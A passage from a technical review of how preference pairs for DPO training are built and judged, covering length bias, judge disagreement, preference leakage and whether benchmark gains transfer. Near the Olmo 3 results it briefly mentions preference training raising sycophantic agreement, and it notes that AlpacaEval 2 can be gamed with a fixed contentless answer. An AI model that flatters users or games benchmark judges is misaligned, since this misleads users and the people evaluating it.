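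Length also makes DPO's gains look larger than they are. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model's win rate by 4.7 points on AlpacaEval, but by only 3.2 on a version that controls for length. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the gains were 8.3 and 7.0 points.

#### Using more generators

Curci and colleagues tested whether variety helps without a judge. They first mixed responses from seven of the models they had used in single pairs. Then they built a more varied set from nine models, sorted into three tiers by benchmark scores. They paired responses from different tiers and marked the one from the higher tier as chosen. The table shows changes in the average of seven benchmarks.

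| Model trained | Single pairs, average | Seven generators | Nine generators | Pool and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

The nine-model set beat the single pairs on three of the four models, mostly by improving IFEval scores. Qwen1.5 4B gained 9.1 points on IFEval but lost 3.1 on GSM8K. The nine-model set also brought in different generators, including some very weak ones that probably widened the quality gap, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. A fairer test, mixing seven of the original generators, added only about 0.2 points on average.

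Variety may have helped so little because the label still depended only on which models wrote the responses. Models in the top tier always won and models in the bottom tier always lost, and every pair contained at least one of them. Recognising nine models is harder than recognising two, but it would still be enough to order every pair. A judge can choose a weaker model's response when it is better, so the label no longer depends only on the models. This may explain much of the success of the pooled, judged data.

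#### Editing and selecting pairs

A more direct method is to turn one response into the other with as few changes as possible. Huang and Goyal describe how D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2024) had a stronger model revise the rejected response to produce the chosen one. In the rice example from the opening section, the reviser would correct 500 grams to 450 and leave the wording and layout alone. Both responses would then have the same bullet points and nearly the same length, so neither feature could predict the label.

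This method again requires a strong model, and the reviser can add its own patterns to the responses. If it usually adds a polite closing sentence, most chosen responses will have one. Editing good responses to make them worse has a similar weakness. In the programming dataset built by inserting bugs, some pairs differed only in their comments.

Huang and Goyal's own method selects from existing responses instead of editing them. It scores each possible pair by its distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), which divides the judged gap by the total amount of difference:

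$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(\text{judged gap}) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}.$$

Here $e$ is the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other, and $p$ is the difference between the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the two responses before training. For example, a pair with a judged gap of 0.04, $e = 400$ and $p = 99$ scores 0.01/500, or 0.00002. A second pair has a smaller gap of 0.03, but with $e = 200$ and $p = 49$ it scores 0.0075/250, or 0.00003. DCRM ranks the second pair higher because quality accounts for more of the difference between its responses.

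The best test compares selection by DCRM with selection by judged gap alone, using the same responses from Gemma and Mistral. On AlpacaEval 2, DCRM raised the length-controlled win rate from 16.2% to 16.8% for Llama 2 7B and from 21.7% to 24.5% for Llama 3.2 1B. In a similar test with responses from Llama 3 8B and Mistral, it raised Gemma 2B's rate from 24.4% to 26.1%. These gains are modest and reflect a judge's opinion. On GSM8K, Llama 2 7B scored 22.9% after training on the Gemma and Mistral pairs selected by DCRM, slightly below its 23.3% before training.

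Similarity is useful only when the quality gap remains. When Huang and Goyal ignored the gap and chose the most similar pairs of Llama 2 7B's own responses, the model scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 22.4% with the full formula.

Training on very similar pairs may also cause likelihood displacement, a risk the DCRM score doesn't measure. Razin and colleagues traced this problem to pairs with similar internal representations, and a correct answer and a minimally edited wrong one could easily form such a pair. The number of edited tokens is not the same as internal similarity, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Developers who use closely matched pairs should still check that the chosen responses remain likely.

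## Whose preferences does the judge's label carry?

The habits described in the previous section mostly come from the models that write the responses. The judge only chooses between two finished responses, but if its choices consistently favour some feature, DPO can exaggerate that feature too. To isolate the judge's effect, researchers have to change the labels while keeping the responses fixed.

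### Relabelling the same pairs

Geng and colleagues ran this test on their best dataset, the pairs from Qwen models with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT once on the size heuristic's labels and once on GPT-4o's. The two sets of labels agreed on 80.5% of the pairs.

| Benchmark | Size heuristic | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 36.1 | 29.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 57.7 | 62.4 |
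| BIG-Bench Hard | 69.4 | 66.5 |
| MATH | 42.6 | 40.6 |
| IFEval | 78.6 | 79.5 |
| Average of ten, without AlpacaEval 2 | 66.1 | 66.2 |

Average scores on the benchmarks other than AlpacaEval 2 are almost identical, although individual scores differ by up to 4.7 points in both directions. On AlpacaEval 2, the model trained on GPT-4o's labels scored 6.2 points lower. If the labels had taught it GPT-4o's preferences, one would expect a higher score, because the benchmark's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, comes from the same family.

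The team attributes the drop to length. GPT-4o probably favoured longer responses when it relabelled the pairs, and the model trained on its labels wrote about 200 characters more per response, which AlpacaEval 2's length correction penalised. This can only be part of the explanation, because the correction estimates the win rate at equal length. It should remove the usual benefit of extra text without penalising the text itself. For the corrected score to fall by six points, the longer responses must have won less often than their length would predict. Chance may also have contributed, since the size-heuristic score comes from the best of five runs.

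The test has limited power to detect a judge's preferences, because four in five labels were the same in both datasets. Changing the judge made more difference in Tsai and colleagues' version of Direct Nash Optimization, but there the judge's scores also determined which responses were paired.

### How do judges differ?

For *JudgeProfile*, Cao and colleagues gave 50,013 pairs from 17 public datasets to 21 judges, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Each judge picked an overall winner and also compared the two responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and humour, one at a time and in both orders. On average, two judges picked the same winner 74.0% of the time but agreed on attributes 88.2% of the time.

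Judges can agree on how two responses differ but disagree on which is better, because they give the differences different weight. For one pair of responses about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which was better. Yet all 19 found response B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found response A more insightful.

The team estimated those weights by fitting a logistic regression for each judge that predicts its overall choices from its attribute comparisons. The weights were stable within a judge, with a reliability of at least 0.91 between two halves of the data, but correlated only 0.61 on average between judges. Each judge therefore has fairly consistent preferences of its own, which a dataset it labels could pass on to models trained on it.

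But some disagreements between judges are about fact rather than taste, so at least one judge must be wrong. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, and on which had the more correct final answer 66.0% of the time. They agreed on harmfulness 91.5% of the time. These figures probably overstate agreement, because they count only comparisons in which each judge gave the same answer whichever response came first.

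Judges also differ in how strongly they favour longer answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* had four judges compare 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions on which researchers had already voted. It then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning with the others held constant. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B strongly favoured longer answers. The human voters and Skywork-Critic 70B, the only one of the four judges trained specifically to judge responses, had almost no preference for length.

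But Skywork was more biased against citations than the human voters were. If an answer's lead in number of citations grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning fell by 12.8 percentage points with Skywork, compared with 3.5 points among the human voters. A developer who replaced Gemma with Skywork would get labels with less bias towards length and more bias against citations.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that even a single judge changes its criteria from one pair of answers to the next, which they call situational preference. To test this, they had a judge write one rubric (a list of criteria) per question and apply it to every pair of answers to that question. The rate at which verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places fell by 16.1%, and a measure of contradictions across the whole set of answers fell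 by 11.0%.

This modestly supports the idea. Most of the inconsistency remained, and a change of pair can't explain why a verdict changes when the same two answers swap places. Fixed criteria may have helped simply by making the judge more careful.

### Do judges agree on clear-cut pairs?

If judges mainly differ in how they weigh qualities, they should all give the same label when one response is better in nearly every way. That would be a strong argument for wide gaps. Suppose two judges decide independently, and each picks the better response with probability $p$. They agree with probability

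$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

If the scores from the opening section are Bradley–Terry rewards, $p$ is 73% for the invitation pair, so two judges agree 61% of the time, not much more often than two coin tosses match. For the rice pair, they agree 99.5% of the time.

Two studies measured how consistency changes with the size of the gap. Feng and colleagues collected two sets of six answers to each of 650 questions. For the easy set, the answers came from six models ranging from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Llama 3.2 1B, so the generator gaps were often wide. For the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) used 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of reading, so the size of each gap didn't depend on a language model. The study compared the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps to the quarter with the largest.

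The table shows how often the verdict stayed the same when the two texts swapped places. In the human test, different people saw each order, so that row measures agreement between people.

| Study | Judge | Close pairs | Clear-cut pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 93% |
| | GPT-5 Chat | 56% | 86% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 78% |
| | Graduate students | 67% | 86% |
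| Brocai and Becker | GPT-5.4 mini | 66% | 96% |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 57% | 96% |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 46% |

Every judge was more consistent on clear-cut pairs, and the way the developer asked for a verdict mattered less on them. When Gemini 2.5 Pro scored two answers separately, its scores matched its direct comparison on 69% of the clear-cut pairs but only 33% of the hard ones, though tied scores may explain some of the mismatches.

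A judge that scores consistently may still disagree with other raters. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) mentions a study of two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel. Few studies directly measure how agreement between different judges varies with the size of the quality gap.

*MindTailor* (2026) had three judges compare emotional-support responses and allowed them to declare ties. Each pair of judges agreed on 66% to 76% of the comparisons. Excluding comparisons that either judge called a tie raised agreement to between 82% and 91%. Part of the increase occurs because two judges are more likely to agree by chance when there are two possible verdicts instead of three.

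Judges also seem to agree with people more when the quality gap is wider. Brocai and Becker cite Zheng and colleagues' finding that disagreements between judges and humans occur mostly on close pairs, where humans also disagree with one another. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), which compares pairs of arguments, the correlation between a judge's choices and the share of people who preferred each argument was 0.49 overall and 0.66 on the pairs with the widest gaps. But another measure of the judge's reliability hardly changed with the gap, and the test wasn't independent because the same judge supplied the scores that defined the gaps.

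The evidence supports using wide gaps, provided that the gaps in quality are real. A developer who keeps the pairs with the widest judged gaps will also keep some in which the preferred response appeals strongly to that judge but not to others, as Deng and colleagues found with reward models. Taking one response from a strong generator and the other from a weak one avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on any judge's scores.

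Wide quality gaps can't remove a bias that all judges share. In the citations study, all four judges favoured answers with more varied sources, about three to four times as strongly as the human voters did. If one response has much more of such a feature, judges will agree on the label because of their shared bias rather than the response's quality.

How closely judges agree with people also depends on the criterion. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five judges and three people rated the same answers to cultural questions. For how well the answers did the task, agreement between judges and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people. For two more subjective criteria, it was 58% and 66% as high.

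#### Why errors on close pairs matter for training

Brocai and Becker argue that mistakes on close pairs do little harm when the goal is to rank texts or models. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood of the result by the difference in reward, which is 1 for the invitation pair and 6 for the rice pair. Random mistakes on close pairs also tend to cancel out over many comparisons. Across their tests, a judge's consistency on clear-cut pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with how well it reproduced the human ranking, compared with 0.25 for its consistency on close pairs.

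By this reasoning, a judge that gets clear-cut pairs right and picks the longer response in close ones is still good for ranking, but it could be a bad source of training data. Plain DPO starts with equal weight on every pair, so thousands of close pairs labelled this way would all push the model towards longer responses. Replacing close pairs with pairs that have a wide quality gap gives the judge fewer chances to choose by length.

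### Preference leakage

A judge's preferences can also distort the measurement of progress if the same judge, or a related model, later grades the trained model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines preference leakage as a score inflated because the model that generated the training data is related to the benchmark's judge. The two can be the same model or members of the same family (such as two versions of GPT), or one can have been fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs.

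Leakage is less direct than self-preference, in which a judge favours its own text, or the bias towards a judge's own model family that Awuni and colleagues measured. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, later research linked self-preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, not only to who wrote it. If so, a model that has learned to write like the judge will benefit even though the judge wrote none of its responses.

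To measure leakage, Li and colleagues trained two copies of a model, called students. One learned by SFT from GPT-4o's responses to 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the other from Gemini 1.5 Flash's responses to the same prompts. GPT-4o and Gemini then each compared the two students' responses on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. If $W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, the leakage score is

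$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}.$$

Each fraction is the amount by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the two judges' average win rate for that student, divided by that average. If each judge gave its own student 62% of the wins and the other student 38%, both averages would be 50% and each fraction would be 12/50, or 24%.

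The table shows the results for Mistral 7B. The right-hand column gives the win rates that would produce each score if the two judges were equally biased.

| How the benchmark judge relates to the source of the training data | Leakage score | Equivalent win rates |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% | 62 to 38 |
| Source learned from the judge's outputs | 19.3% or 22.3% | 60 to 40 or 61 to 39 |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% | 54 to 46 |
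| Same family, different series | 2.8% | 51 to 49 |
| Same model, but it only labelled pairs for DPO | 5.2% | 53 to 47 |

One inheritance score comes from using the same prompts both times, and the other from using new prompts the second time. The low score for a different series is hard to interpret, because the judges in that test were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. A weaker judge makes more random choices, which also pull win rates towards 50%.

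The last row is the most relevant to preference data. The team trained Mistral on human-written instruction data, then sampled two responses to each prompt and had GPT-4o or Gemini choose between them. Leakage fell to about a fifth of its level under SFT, which suggests that a judge's preferences transfer much less through its labels than through its own writing. But the team didn't vary the quality gap, so it's unknown whether pairs with a large gap would reduce leakage further.

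Some preference datasets combine both routes because the judge also writes some of the responses. GPT-4 wrote some of the responses it judged for UltraFeedback. GPT-4o did the same in Tsai and colleagues' version of Direct Nash Optimization, and it also judged the benchmark.

The leakage score only compares the two judges with each other, so it can't detect a bias they share. When the team paired GPT-4o with Llama 3.3 70B, leakage was close to zero, at −0.1% for Mistral 7B and 1.7% for Qwen 2.5 14B. This may mean that neither judge was biased, or that both were biased toward the same habits.

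Much of the bias seems to come from style. The judges' accuracy at recognising their own students' responses was mostly around or below chance, but a small trained classifier identified which of three students had written a response 82.4% of the time. In a later run with Gemini 2.0 as the judge, the GPT–Gemini leakage score was 17.5%. It fell to 9.0% when another model rewrote the responses to remove their style, and to 9.8% when that model removed their formatting instead. Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on subjective tasks such as writing. It also rose steadily with the share of the training data that came from the related model, with no clear safe level.

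### What reduces one judge's influence?

The simplest precaution is to use a benchmark judge from a model family that includes neither the response generators nor the judge that labelled the data. This reduces leakage, but the labels still reflect the original judge's preferences.

Telling a judge to ignore its bias does little. When the citations study added an instruction not to favour length, all four judges kept at least 97% of their verdicts. Li and colleagues tested several remedies with GPT-4 as the judge, using human-labelled comparisons between responses from models trained on its outputs and responses from other models. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred the models trained on its outputs than wrongly rejected them. The difference was 17.8 percentage points at first, 18.3 with a revised prompt and 15.6 when GPT-4 reasoned step by step. Adjusting its scores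 using a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3.

#### Panels of judges

A panel can cancel out tastes that differ between judges. Feng and colleagues found that combining the verdicts of three weaker judges reduced inconsistency by 13% on clear-cut pairs and 4% on close pairs, compared with the best of the three. With three stronger judges, the reductions were 7% and 2%. Having several copies of one model debate the answer usually increased inconsistency, and more than doubled it for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on clear-cut pairs.

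These tests measure consistency, not agreement with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families agreed with human ratings more closely than one large judge did. But a panel keeps any bias that its members share. A vote among the four judges in the citations study would probably weaken Gemma's and Qwen's preference for length but keep the shared preference for varied sources.

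#### Rubrics and new weights

A rubric lists the criteria a judge should look for, but it doesn't determine how much each should count. Cao and colleagues compared rubrics with a method they call reweighting, which keeps a judge's attribute comparisons and learns new weights for them from labelled examples. Across four judges, a rubric with six criteria raised agreement with the reference labels by 1.2 to 3.0 percentage points, while reweighting the same six attributes raised it by 2.5 to 4.8 points.

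With all 87 attributes, reweighting improved all 21 judges and raised average agreement from 66.5% to 72.0%. With only 256 labels per dataset, it beat fine-tuning on the same number for all four judges tested. But the reference labels reflect different preferences in different datasets, so a developer who reweights a judge still has to decide whose labels it should match. Wordier responses tended to win in one of the 17 datasets, Nectar, which has AI-generated labels, and to lose in another, whose labels come from a benchmark.

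#### Human labels on contested pairs

People often disagree on the same pairs that model judges do, so using human labels instead may not resolve the disagreement. In 23% of the *JudgeProfile* pairs, at least a third of the judges that picked a winner disagreed with the majority. When seven people compared the responses in 21 cases where models had disagreed, two of them picked the same winner only 57.6% of the time.

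He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found similar splits in software engineering. Six volunteers rated 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes, from 0 to 4 on how well each described the change and the reason for it. Their scores differed by at least 2 points on nearly half of the messages.

On such contested items, a judge can appear to agree with the pooled human score better than people agree with one another. Much of this advantage can come from how researchers select the items. If they pick items because certain raters disagreed, those raters will agree poorly, while any outsider whose scores fall near the middle will seem to agree well. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place on contested code summaries, the human showed the same apparent advantage. The judges from the original studies scored below a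 comparable human baseline overall, and newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did not consistently do better.

In training data, one person's label on a contested pair mostly replaces the judge's taste with that person's. Several labels per pair would preserve the disagreement, and a soft-label loss could train on it. If five of seven people prefer one response, the target is a 71% preference, which is a margin of about 0.9 in log-odds.

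Discarding the pairs on which judges from different families disagree takes fewer resources. This would remove 23% of the *JudgeProfile* pairs under the one-third rule. It should also widen the average quality gap, although Brocai and Becker know of no systematic study of how closely disagreement correlates with the gap.

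## Do gains on preference benchmarks carry over to other judges and tasks?

Gains on preference benchmarks mostly carry over to other judges and tasks, but they look much larger on AlpacaEval 2 than they are. Critics argue that preference training optimises for the opinion of one judge or one family of judges. If they are right, scores should rise on preference benchmarks but stay flat or fall when a different judge or human raters compare the models, or when a program checks the answers. Two recent studies appear to have found this pattern, but neither result is solid. The best evidence against the criticism is the set of scores that the Olmo 3 team published for each stage of training.

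### Old models under a new judge

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) compared SimPO, DPO and several other methods on UltraFeedback pairs and released the trained models. On Arena-Hard, every method beat the SFT model it started from. OpenAI has since retired the version of GPT-4 Turbo that served as the judge, so *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) retested the released Llama 3 8B models with GPT-4.1 as the judge. It used the original prompts, comparing each model's answers with those of an early GPT-4, and the hard prompts from a newer version of Arena-Hard, comparing them with those of OpenAI's o3-mini. In the table, every row after the first is DPO or an alternative to it.

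| Training | GPT-4 Turbo, original prompts | GPT-4.1, original prompts | GPT-4.1, newer prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.3 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| CPO | 5.8 | 22.4 | 7.4 |
| SimPO | 23.4 | 20.1 | 1.8 |
| DPO | 15.9 | 16.3 | 2.3 |
| R-DPO | 17.2 | 14.5 | 1.4 |
| IPO | 17.8 | 13.4 | 1.4 |
| ORPO | 10.8 | 12.4 | 1.1 |
| KTO | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.7 |
| SLiC-HF | 6.0 | 7.7 | 0.5 |

With GPT-4.1 as the judge, every preference-trained model scores below the SFT model. SimPO scores 6.3 points lower on the original prompts, which is well outside the margins of error.

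But apart from CPO, each preference-trained model scored within 4.4 points of its original result. CPO moved from last place to first among these models, and DPO overtook IPO. The SFT model's score changed far more, rising eightfold. If the preference-trained models had learned habits that raise scores under GPT-4 Turbo but not under GPT-4.1, their scores should have dropped.

The new SFT score is also suspiciously high, since it exceeds the 22.3% that Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meta's finished chat model of the same size, achieved under the original judge. GPT-4.1 may rate the SFT model's style much higher than the original judge did, or the two teams may have run the SFT model with different settings. CPO's loss includes a term for imitating the chosen response, which might keep the trained model's style closer to the SFT model's, but the losses of ORPO and SLiC-HF include one too, and their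 scores barely changed.

The newer prompts don't provide independent confirmation, because the judge was the same and the models were presumably run the same way. Qu and colleagues conclude only that scores from the old and new setups may not be comparable, and they left Arena-Hard out of their main results. A better test would be to have GPT-4.1 compare the SFT model's responses directly with SimPO's.

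Preference benchmarks also gave different results in the original study. DPO raised Llama 3 8B Instruct from 26.0% to 40.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 22.3% to 32.6% on Arena-Hard. Its MT-Bench score barely changed, going from 8.1 to 8.0 with GPT-4 as the judge and from 6.9 to 7.0 with GPT-4 Turbo. Meng and colleagues say that MT-Bench, with only 80 questions, separates methods poorly. But DPO raised the two MT-Bench scores by 1.1 and 1.3 points when they started from a Llama 3 8B model that had gone through only SFT. Since MT-Bench can register a large improvement, the Instruct model probably improved less than AlpacaEval 2 suggests.

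### Does a higher win rate cost general ability?

Qu and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B on UltraFeedback with 11 preference methods. They tested the models on GSM8K and on five multiple-choice tests of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness. DPO raised the average score across the six tests from 62.2 to 65.7 for Llama and from 72.6 to 74.1 for Qwen. On GSM8K, Llama's score rose from 49.2% to 55.0% and Qwen's from 82.2% to 84.5%.

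SimPO also raised Llama's GSM8K score, to 52.5%, and the team got very similar results from the models Meng's team had released. So a model that scored below its SFT baseline on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, scored above it on school mathematics. Multiple-choice tests don't measure how well a model writes a full response, as Arena-Hard does, but these results are evidence against a general loss of ability.

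Models with higher AlpacaEval 2 win rates tended to have higher averages on the six tests. Across the SFT model and the 11 preference-trained ones, the correlation was 0.60 for Llama and 0.75 for Qwen. If the gains came from narrow optimisation for the benchmark, we would expect no correlation or a negative one.

There were serious exceptions that a developer looking only at AlpacaEval 2 would have missed. R-DPO, which penalises length, brought Llama's length-controlled win rate on that benchmark to 19.5%, slightly above DPO's 19.2%, but cut its GSM8K score by nearly 10 points. ORPO slightly raised Qwen's win rate but cut its GSM8K score by almost 15 points.

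#### The 1.5-point drop

The other result that seems to support the charge comes from Najafi and Fyshe's *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025). They compared DPO and SimPO with their own method, MMPO, on four models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained on UltraFeedback plus about 12,000 pairs from another dataset. They measured accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests and the length-controlled win rate against each model's SFT version on AlpacaEval 2's questions. They averaged the win rates from two judges, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

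On the 360-million-parameter model, DPO achieved the highest win rate of any method, 71.8%, but its accuracy was 1.5 points lower than MMPO's (35.0% against 36.5%). Random guessing would score about 29%, so 1.5 points is a noticeable share of the model's margin above chance. This compares two preference methods, so it doesn't show that DPO made the model worse than it was after SFT. The result also did not hold for the 8-billion-parameter model, where the DPO run with the best win rate beat its MMPO counterpart by 1.2 points on win rate and 2.6 on accuracy.

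Comparing DPO's runs with one another gives a better idea of the trade-off. The team trained each model for five epochs at three values of β and tested it along the way. The DPO checkpoint with the best win rate was less accurate than the most accurate DPO checkpoint at every model size:

| Model | Accuracy at the best win rate | Best accuracy | Win rate given up for the best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
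| SmolLM2 135M | 32.8 | 33.1 | 10.1 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 35.0 | 36.6 | 14.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.7 | 47.7 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.4 | 59.2 | 0.5 |

The best checkpoint on one measure will rarely be the best on another, so some shortfall is inevitable. For the largest model, a developer could have gained 1.8 points of accuracy by accepting a win rate half a point lower.

Too much training can lower both accuracy and win rate. Najafi and Fyshe report that every method can lose some accuracy by the fifth epoch. With β at 0.01, the judges' win rate for the 1-billion-parameter DPO model over the SFT model fell from 44.7% to 11.8%. Overtraining can therefore show up on a preference benchmark, though it doesn't always.

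The training settings may also have affected the comparison. The team tuned each method by how accurately the model ordered held-out preference pairs, which is not the same as how well it writes. When Meng and colleagues raised the margin that SimPO requires between the two responses, accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving, but the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose and then fell.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

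Ettinger and colleagues tested Olmo 3's direct-answer models on 20 benchmarks after SFT, after DPO and after the final stage of reinforcement learning (RL). The DPO data combined size-heuristic pairs with judged pairs. The table shows a selection of the results, and its last row averages every benchmark except AlpacaEval 2.

| Benchmark | 7B: SFT | DPO | RL | 32B: SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
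| AlpacaEval 2 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 51.0 | 69.3 | 71.2 | 69.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| IFBench (unfamiliar instructions) | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
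| PopQA (factual recall) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Average of the other 19 | 44.3 | 50.4 | 53.9 | 52.6 | 60.9 | 66.6 |

At both sizes, DPO raised 17 of the 19 scores outside AlpacaEval 2, so the claim that other abilities stay flat or decline is wrong for this model. However, its AlpacaEval 2 score rose about three and a half times as much as its scores on the other tests did on average. Although points on different tests aren't equivalent, the AlpacaEval 2 gain badly overstates the model's overall progress.

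The exceptions at 7 billion parameters were two programming tests, where scores fell by 1.2 points on LiveCodeBench and 0.6 on the other. At 32 billion, the LiveCodeBench score rose by 14.2 points, so DPO doesn't generally harm programming. The larger model's safety score fell, which is more worrying. If that score is read as a pass rate, failures rose from 7.9% to 11.1%, an increase of about 40%. None of the 20 benchmarks is designed to detect the rise in sycophantic agreement described earlier.

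Olmo 3 is a favourable case for preference training. Mathematics and programming prompts made up about a quarter of its preference data, so the gains on MATH don't show that pairs about ordinary conversation improve mathematics. The team also tuned its recipe on its development benchmarks, which tends to inflate the scores on them. Scores on IFBench, which was not one of those benchmarks, rose by 1.9 points for the smaller model and 6.6 for the larger. The gains can't all be attributed to the judge, since many of the pairs were made without one. In the development runs described earlier, however, judged pairs alone also raised scores outside AlpacaEval 2.

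RL then moved AlpacaEval 2 and most other scores in opposite directions. The larger model lost 9.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 while its average on the other tests rose by 5.6, so AlpacaEval 2 does not measure overall ability. On the smaller model, LiveCodeBench recovered to well above its SFT level, but PopQA and safety scores fell below their SFT levels.

### Unrelated judges and human voters

Labels from a GPT judge can't explain every gain on AlpacaEval 2, because some models improved without any. During DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model trained only on pairs that preferred a larger Qwen model's response to a smaller one's, and its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 43.9 to 50.6. The benchmark's standard judge is a GPT model, unrelated to Qwen. Other abilities again improved less. The average of the other 16 benchmarks rose by 1.9 points, with 10 up and 6 down, and both instruction-following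 tests fell by about two points.

In Najafi and Fyshe's study, the best 8-billion-parameter DPO model beat its SFT version in 64.5% of comparisons, averaged over two judges, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude is unrelated to GPT-4, which labelled UltraFeedback. Najafi and Fyshe published only the average, so the improvement may have been smaller with Claude as judge than with GPT-4o mini.

A gain against one opponent may not carry over to another, even when the judge stays the same. In the third round of Tsai and colleagues' version of Direct Nash Optimization, the Mistral model's length-controlled win rate rose from 13.6% to 18.4% against GPT-4o but fell from 38.7% to 38.2% against an older GPT-4. They suggest that training on GPT-4o's responses made the model write more like GPT-4o, which the judge may treat differently when GPT-4o is also the opponent. They did not test this, and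 each figure comes from a single run.

#### What people preferred

The most direct human evidence comes from Chatbot Arena's public votes. Meng and colleagues used SimPO to train Gemma 2 9B on pairs ranked by a reward model. The trained Gemma model rose from 36th to 25th place, making it the highest-ranked model under 10 billion parameters in September 2024. The voters had no connection to the reward model, so the improvement did not just reflect that model's scoring.

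The human ranking supports a gain, but not one as large as AlpacaEval 2 suggests. On that benchmark, the same training raised Gemma's length-controlled win rate from 51.1% to 72.4%, 17 points above a later version of GPT-4 Turbo. Human voters still ranked 24 models above the newly trained Gemma. The ranking also doesn't show how often people preferred the new version to the old one, or how much its 17% longer responses influenced them.

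Other small models have also scored surprisingly well on AlpacaEval 2. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 44.7% after SimPO training, compared with 34.4% for the 70B model. Tsai and colleagues also got an 8B Llama model to outscore the 70B one, but they caution that this is a result under one protocol, not a ranking of the models. They did not run a human study or test general abilities. Research they cite shows that AlpacaEval 2 can be gamed with a fixed answer that has no useful content.

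AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled ranking of many different models has a correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena's. This doesn't guarantee that the benchmark measures improvement accurately once developers train models towards judges' preferences, and Tsai and colleagues note that the correlation applies only to the standard judge and opponent.

The Olmo 3 team's own impressions also sometimes conflicted with checkable tests. Ettinger and colleagues' cap on length differences lowered the model's scores on MATH and AIME after DPO. Yet in informal "vibe tests", the staff almost always preferred its shorter, more direct answers. Although these were not controlled experiments, they suggest that a checkable score can also fail to reflect what users want.

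### Do responses become less varied?

Preference training could raise scores by making a model repeat one reliable kind of response. Ettinger and colleagues provide some evidence on this from Olmo 3's reasoning model. Its entropy was lower after DPO, so its output was less varied in the sense that it concentrated more of its probability on fewer next tokens.

The DPO model nevertheless solved a wider range of problems than the SFT model. The team measured pass@K, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in K attempts, on the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The DPO model stayed ahead even with 32 attempts per problem. If DPO had only made the model more likely to give solutions it could already find, the SFT model should have caught up with that many attempts.

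This result covers only mathematics, where varied attempts are useful because one of them may be right. A model could solve more AIME problems and still give every story the same tone or every essay the same structure.

Forcing a model to keep its entropy high may not help. When Najafi and Fyshe added a term for this to MMPO, their 360-million-parameter model did worse on both the preference benchmark and the multiple-choice tests. The experiment provides little evidence about methods that encourage a variety of ideas, which is different from random variation in word choice.

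### Mixing judged and checkable rewards

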